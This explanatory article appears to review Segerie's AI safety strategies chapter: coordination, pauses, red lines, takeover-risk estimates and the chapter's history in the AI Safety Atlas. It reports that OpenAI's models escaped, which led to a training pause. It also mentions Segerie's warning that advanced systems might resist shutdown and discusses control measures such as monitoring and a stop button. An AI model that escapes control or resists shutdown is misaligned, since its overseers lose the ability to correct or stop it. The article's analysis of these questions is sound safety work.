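Segerie thinks Davidad's plan would be a true solution if it worked, but he describes all plans of this kind as far from complete. When Segerie wrote this, Davidad (David Dalrymple) was leading a program to try to develop the plan at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

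Since then, the mathematical part has become much easier. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. According to its November article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Formal verification therefore looks less like the bottleneck. But a proof covers only what the simulation includes. Proving that a power grid's controller can never overload a line in the simulation doesn't guarantee the safety of a real line that the simulation leaves out. Better theorem proving doesn't help people write down everything that matters about the world, or agree on what the constraints should be.

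Segerie admits that these plans carry a high alignment tax. They therefore fail one of his own requirements, since a company racing its competitors has little reason to accept it. He concludes that the plans would need international cooperation, which leads to his last strategy.

### The case for waiting

World coordination (Strategy F) would delay superintelligence and its benefits, which Segerie accepts might include curing cancer or helping solve climate change. But he notes that Leike, then a head of the Superalignment team, put the probability of doom between 10% and 90%. Segerie thinks it could be better to wait a few years until that number is more reasonable, and he wants the public to decide on this tradeoff democratically.

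Waiting reduces the risk only if people use the time well. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they wouldn't, because alignment research needs capable models to study. It points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly did theory. This objection to pausing was stronger then than it is now, because today's models give researchers plenty to study and would still be available if development of more capable ones stopped.

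Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much coordination might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites his figure of about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he first estimated about 7%, and more recently about 19%. These are one forecaster's judgments, and the revision shows how unstable they are. Even at the higher figure, the risk would fall by more than half, but a 19% chance of takeover would still be terrible after the world had done nearly everything Segerie asks.

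Segerie also argues that specialized AI could provide many of the benefits in the meantime, in fields such as medicine, weather forecasting and materials science. He cites AlphaGeometry, which he says can reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this slightly overstates its ability. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trieu Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for an average gold medalist. It combined a language model, which suggested extra points and lines, with a program that drew logical conclusions from them. It could not attempt the contest's other problems, which cover algebra, number theory and combinatorics.

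The example is also outdated, because general-purpose agents now produce results far beyond olympiad level. In September 2026, the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Specialized systems might have done as well with the same investment, and they may still be the safer choice. But giving up general agents would now mean losing more than it seemed to in 2024.

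Segerie's remaining argument is against what he calls the myth of inevitability. Humanity has chosen not to pursue human cloning, he writes, and could make the same choice about superintelligence. Cloning shows that restraint is possible, but it offered neither a military advantage nor large profits, so it was much easier to give up than superintelligence would be.

### Whether rivals would stop

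The obvious objection to stopping is that a country that stops will be overtaken by one that doesn't. Segerie mentions the danger of a race but does not explain how to persuade a rival to stop or how to check that it has.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, answers that it doesn't matter who builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, because both sides would lose. On this view, a government that understood the danger would stop out of self-interest. But a government that thinks it could control a superintelligence, or safely stop just short of building one, still has a reason to race.

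Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to supply the missing mechanisms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe AI applications. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used for training, and inspectors would verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely less on trust and expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. This needs no treaty, but safety would depend on each side reading the other's intentions correctly.

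*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* concludes that a global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is very short, but that it is the least viable of the strategies compared. American policy gives little reason to think a moratorium is more viable than that. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" the idea of a global scheme for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

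### Red lines and pauses

Segerie has been working on the political side of this problem as one of two lead organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. It launched on 22 September 2025, and its supporters now include more than 300 prominent figures, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. He has also turned against one idea listed in the overview, a shared AI laboratory modeled on CERN. He now calls it a distraction and suspects that people like it because building something together sounds more attractive than a ban.

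The Call gives examples of possible red lines, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but endorses none of them. LessWrong commenter habryka objected that everyone would like some clear line, and that the real question is where to put it. Segerie replied that naming a specific line would probably have ended the project, because even the core team was unsure about the wording, and that negotiators would have to settle it. Leaving the lines unspecified is a reasonable way to collect signatures, but it means the signatures don't show agreement on any particular limit, least of all a halt to superintelligence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that when Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance, more than 200 called for red lines but only 15 mentioned superintelligence.

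*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross a red line, as nuclear plant operators must show that serious accidents are extremely unlikely. It acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably can't do this and would need new designs that make safety verifiable. With a precise red line, such a rule would give companies an incentive they now lack to pay for Strategy E. It could also amount to a ban on current frontier models, which helps explain why governments may prefer vague red lines.

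The Call's deadline is only weeks away. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, endorsed the idea of international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). But the headline of a late November Euronews report, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), suggests that the UN is already looking well past the end of 2026. David Manheim, another LessWrong writer, has warned that red lines in general help only if they have force behind them, and that drawing more lines nobody can enforce is at best unhelpful.

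Companies have acted sooner than governments, but they have not gone far. After its models escaped, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for its latest deployment models, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Segerie urged Anthropic to pause as well, even for a week. He argued that a pause sets a precedent and, unlike publishing a safety standard, requires a company to give something up. Some readers suspected that OpenAI lost little by pausing, since it may have needed to repair its training environments anyway.

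Anthropic eventually delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training; smaller-scale research continues. The delay sets a precedent close to what Segerie had asked for, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in their December response to Amodei's essay, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

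## How did it become a textbook chapter, and what is known about its use in teaching?

"AI Safety Strategies Landscape" grew out of course material. Segerie taught the Turing Seminar, an accredited course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two selective French schools. Its syllabus loosely followed AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's introductory course. When Segerie and his co-authors first sought funding for the textbook on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, he had led the seminar three times, taught at six ML4Good bootcamps, and reached more than 200 students in two years. They were expanding the seminar into a book and revising each draft based on what students said confused them.

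In the writers' first table of contents, the chapter on strategies is titled "Solution landscape" and covers strategies, their trade-offs and replies to naive solutions. An audio copy of the post, Segerie's *Chapter 3* (2024), preserves the title he first used on 9 May 2024, "Chapter 3 - Solutions Landscape". "Strategies" suits the text better, since it offers few actual solutions. In another early edit, Segerie added a sentence to the opening note that is missing from the audio copy: "Alignment is only one class of strategy to achieve AI safety." He later announced the book's present name, the AI Safety Atlas, in a Manifund comment.

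### One text instead of a list of links

The writers' main complaint was that most AI safety courses were lists of links to blog posts and papers. These posts often assume knowledge from several others, which link to still more, so one item on a syllabus can take a newcomer far longer to read than its length suggests. Authors also use different words for closely related ideas, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming". A single text can define each term once and use it consistently.

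Markov Grey, who became the book's main author, joined BlueDot-style groups in which about half the participants had left by the fourth week. Often only two or three of the original ten to twelve still came regularly at the end. Participants complained most about the pace, or about advertised reading times that were far too short. This is suggestive, but people drop out of such courses for many reasons. Comparing dropout rates in groups that read the Atlas with those in groups that read the links would test whether the Atlas helps, but the writers give no such comparison. They do report that students who could choose overwhelmingly picked the single text.

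In their second request on Manifund, from 2025, they also argue that a writer has to explain an idea only once, while every reader of a bad explanation has to puzzle it out separately. They estimate that upgrading one section of a chapter takes at least 20 hours. If 400 readers each saved three minutes as a result, they would save 20 hours in total.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use the Risks chapter in a bootcamp, watched a talk based on it and noticed an important omission. The talk cited a study in which language models told students how to order a deadly pathogen, but didn't mention that the models' plans contained critical failures and would not have worked. Acelas still thought the talk was worth giving at ML4Good, but didn't want it to be the only perspective participants heard. One advantage of the old lists of links is that someone who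 reads a study directly can catch such omissions.

BlueDot selects good existing explanations and builds a course around them. Dan Hendrycks's textbook from the Center for AI Safety is closer to the Atlas because it is also a continuous text. It is meant for readers from any academic background, and much of it covers safety engineering, collective action problems and complex systems. The Atlas writers call the two books complementary and argue that theirs goes deeper into technical work. By their account, Hendrycks's book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection, while the Atlas has whole chapters on evaluations and interpretability.

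The later chapters have that advantage. The strategies chapter is a broad survey, and Segerie gives safety engineering ideas such as the Swiss cheese model only a few paragraphs. A student would probably learn more about those ideas from Hendrycks.

### Who paid for it and who wrote it

The first donor was Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training program MATS, who had a budget to distribute through Manifund. Kidd thought the field should grow 10 to 100 times larger over the next 10 to 20 years, with student groups driving much of that growth. Kidd also thought these groups needed ready-made courses. Kidd liked BlueDot's courses but saw no reason for BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety to be the only suppliers. Segerie's posts and the good feedback from early classes had impressed Kidd, and the book would be free for anyone to reuse.

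Kidd gave the minimum the project needed to go ahead, so that Grey could start full-time work at once. The large grantmaker Open Philanthropy also supported the book, which Kidd had thought fairly unlikely. Together the two grants paid for the first six months.

Kidd also had reservations. Kidd did not know Grey well, nor the proposed editor, Vincent Corruble, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University. Kidd considered AI safety strategy and governance critical parts of the book and advised the team to recruit more editors with experience in them. Another commenter, Loppukilpailija, agreed and suggested setting aside time to collect detailed feedback from many experts.

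The team acted on the governance half of this advice. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, joined as an author, and Martinet, Grey and Cizem wrote a second version of the governance chapter, *Chapter 4*. The evidence of extra help with strategy is weaker. The front page of the strategies chapter, Segerie's *Chapter 03* (2024), names Segerie as sole author and lists Martinet among 18 people in the acknowledgments. That is more help than Segerie credited in the post, which thanked Grey, the contributing author Jeanne Salle and the ML4Good participants. But the chapter needed specialist editors more than most, because it compares monitored APIs, treaties and formal proofs.

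By 2025 Grey was the only person working on the book full-time. He wrote, built the website and made videos, while Segerie led the organization and its scientific direction. In their second funding request, they offered donors four packages, from €47,000 for six months to €183,000 for a year. The cheapest would pay for significant improvements to four chapters. Strategies was listed first, so they evidently did not consider it finished.

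### What changed between the post and the chapter

CeSIA keeps a public copy of the book on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The comparison below is between the post and that copy as it stood from July 2025 to February 2026. The book's main website may have a newer version of the chapter.

| Subject | Post | Atlas copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening note | Segerie explains why he wrote the text and how confident he is | Removed |
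| Sources | Often a bare link marked "s" or "source" | Usually author and year |
| Agreed requirements for an alignment solution | Five | Four |
| Basic control measures | Confinement, a stop button, monitoring | Confinement, monitoring |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | A current plan | A past plan |
| World coordination | No letter of its own | Strategy F |

The groups of strategies and most of the wording are the same. The front page dates the last update to 1 May 2024, eight days before the post appeared, but at least one page must have been updated later. On the superintelligence page, CeSIA calls Jan Leike the former co-head of the Superalignment team, and Leike didn't leave OpenAI until mid-May.

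Adding authors and years helps students a lot. Readers of the post often had to click a link to find out whose work Segerie was relying on, which is close to what the writers disliked about other courses. But removing the opening note is a loss, because students no longer learn which parts of the survey Segerie trusted most.

The dropped alignment requirement was that a solution should address all potential difficulties before they occur in critical systems. Segerie had admitted that some of these difficulties might be unpredictable, so nobody could have checked whether a plan met the requirement. CeSIA's *AGI Safety* also attributes the two disputed requirements, the pivotal act and the strawberry problem, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of AI takeover. Students can therefore see that the idea of burning all the world's GPUs came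 from one school of thought.

The omission of the stop button is harder to explain. In the post, Segerie warned that an advanced system might resist being shut down, and suggested testing whether it could. CeSIA's *Definitions* still gives a kill switch as an example of control, so students read about the idea without the proposed test.

Only one verdict became noticeably harsher in the Atlas copy. Segerie had written that it was "not impossible" that OpenAI had missed whole classes of risk in its Superalignment plan, and the Atlas wording is "likely". Other passages needed updating but stayed the same. In February 2026, about 17 months after OpenAI released o1, the textbook still included the claim that "the vast majority of AI do not reason in English". In July 2025, the superintelligence page still used GPT-4 as its example of a current system.

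### Its place in the book

Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) explain the order of the nine chapters in *AI Safety Atlas*. The first describes what AI can do and how fast it is improving, and the second describes what could go wrong. Strategies comes third, so that readers see the range of possible responses before they study any of them closely. The next two chapters cover governance and evaluations, and the last four cover technical topics: specifying goals, how goals carry over to new situations, supervising systems smarter than people, and interpretability.

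This explains why Segerie is so brief about alignment research. He lists its main aims and refers the reader to a later chapter for each one. For better theories of agency, that chapter is "Agent Foundations", which is not among the nine chapters. In 2025 the writers planned to add it only if they received their largest funding package.

The book's introduction also makes the strategies chapter sound more complete than it is. In it, Grey and colleagues give governance and safety culture as examples of strategies for systemic risks, but the chapter classifies both as measures against every risk.

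The risks covered in the two chapters also no longer match. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which appears to be a newer version of the Risks chapter, has sections on five gradual systemic risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement, in which people become too dependent on AI. Segerie's list also includes value lock-in, his entry on disempowerment is close to enfeeblement, and he touches on unemployment under mental health. But he has no separate entry for the erosion of shared knowledge, so a student who has just read about that risk would find little in his chapter on what to do about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also has a section on accidents, which Segerie's list lacks.

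### Who uses it

The 2025 funding request reports that more than 400 students at several institutions had adopted the material within six months. The programs it lists add up to 460 to 480 people: 250 at ML4Good, about 100 at the two French schools, about 80 in AI Safety Collab, and 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. But the figures for ML4Good and the French schools are annual, so the total may not represent six months of teaching.

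About three quarters of the listed students were at ML4Good, which Segerie founded, or in the university course he created, so the writers' description of this growth as largely organic is only partly convincing. They say that they spent nothing on marketing and that course organizers chose the text on its merits. The Vancouver group is better evidence of organic growth, though much smaller, because it used the Atlas once and then chose it again. Its organizer, Josh Thorsteinson, called the book the best and most up-to-date introduction of its kind that he knew, though he is also thanked in Segerie's chapter.

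CeSIA later published higher figures. As of January 2026, its *Impact* page listed about 150 university students a year and more than 550 a year in AI safety programs, with over 1,000 students reached directly in total. It also listed 7,300 independent readers a year, a projection from website traffic. The program total includes more than 300 people in AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025, but CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, as of October 2025, lists 236 people in that program's largest group. The two pages may count affiliated groups differently, but CeSIA doesn't explain the gap.

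Of the 31 completed courses listed, 15 were ML4Good bootcamps, including the first ones in Canada, Asia and Latin America. The others include courses run by groups in India, Norway, Hungary and London, and by a Russian-speaking group. Several belonged to AI Safety Collab, which also has its own entries, so the 31 courses do not represent 31 independent decisions to use the book. An AI Safety Collab course and its Hungarian branch were still listed as active that October. The Turing Seminar, where the text began, was still running under Segerie in 2026.

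BlueDot is not on the list. The writers had hoped it would use their book in its introductory course, which they expected to enroll 1,000 students a year. They had some reason for hope, since 90% of ML4Good participants preferred a draft of the book to BlueDot's materials, according to the first funding request. The request doesn't include the number of people asked or the wording of the question, and Segerie often taught at these bootcamps, so participants may have preferred the book partly because they liked him as a teacher.

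Reader ratings are a little more informative because they distinguish between chapters. In 2025, newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. The writers were aiming for 4.5 on both understanding and willingness to recommend the book. They do not publish a separate score for Strategies, but it probably counts as an older chapter, given its date and its place on the list of chapters to improve. The writers had used their newer method, in which AI tools help search and analyze hundreds of sources, only for the evaluations chapter and parts of the Risks chapter.

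All these figures come from people who were promoting the book or raising money for it. Nearly all concern the book as a whole, so a student counted as using the Atlas may never have opened the third chapter. The ratings also measure how well readers think they understood the text, not whether they can explain, for example, why monitored APIs fail once an equally capable open model exists. Teachers' comments are more specific about what helped. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the book was in development, wrote that most of the work of running a class was already done in the discussion guide.

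Courses that use the Atlas can award certificates, typically to students who attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the book, take part in discussions and submit a final project or equivalent. Those projects could show what students learned, but CeSIA publishes no marks or completion rates with its enrollment figures.
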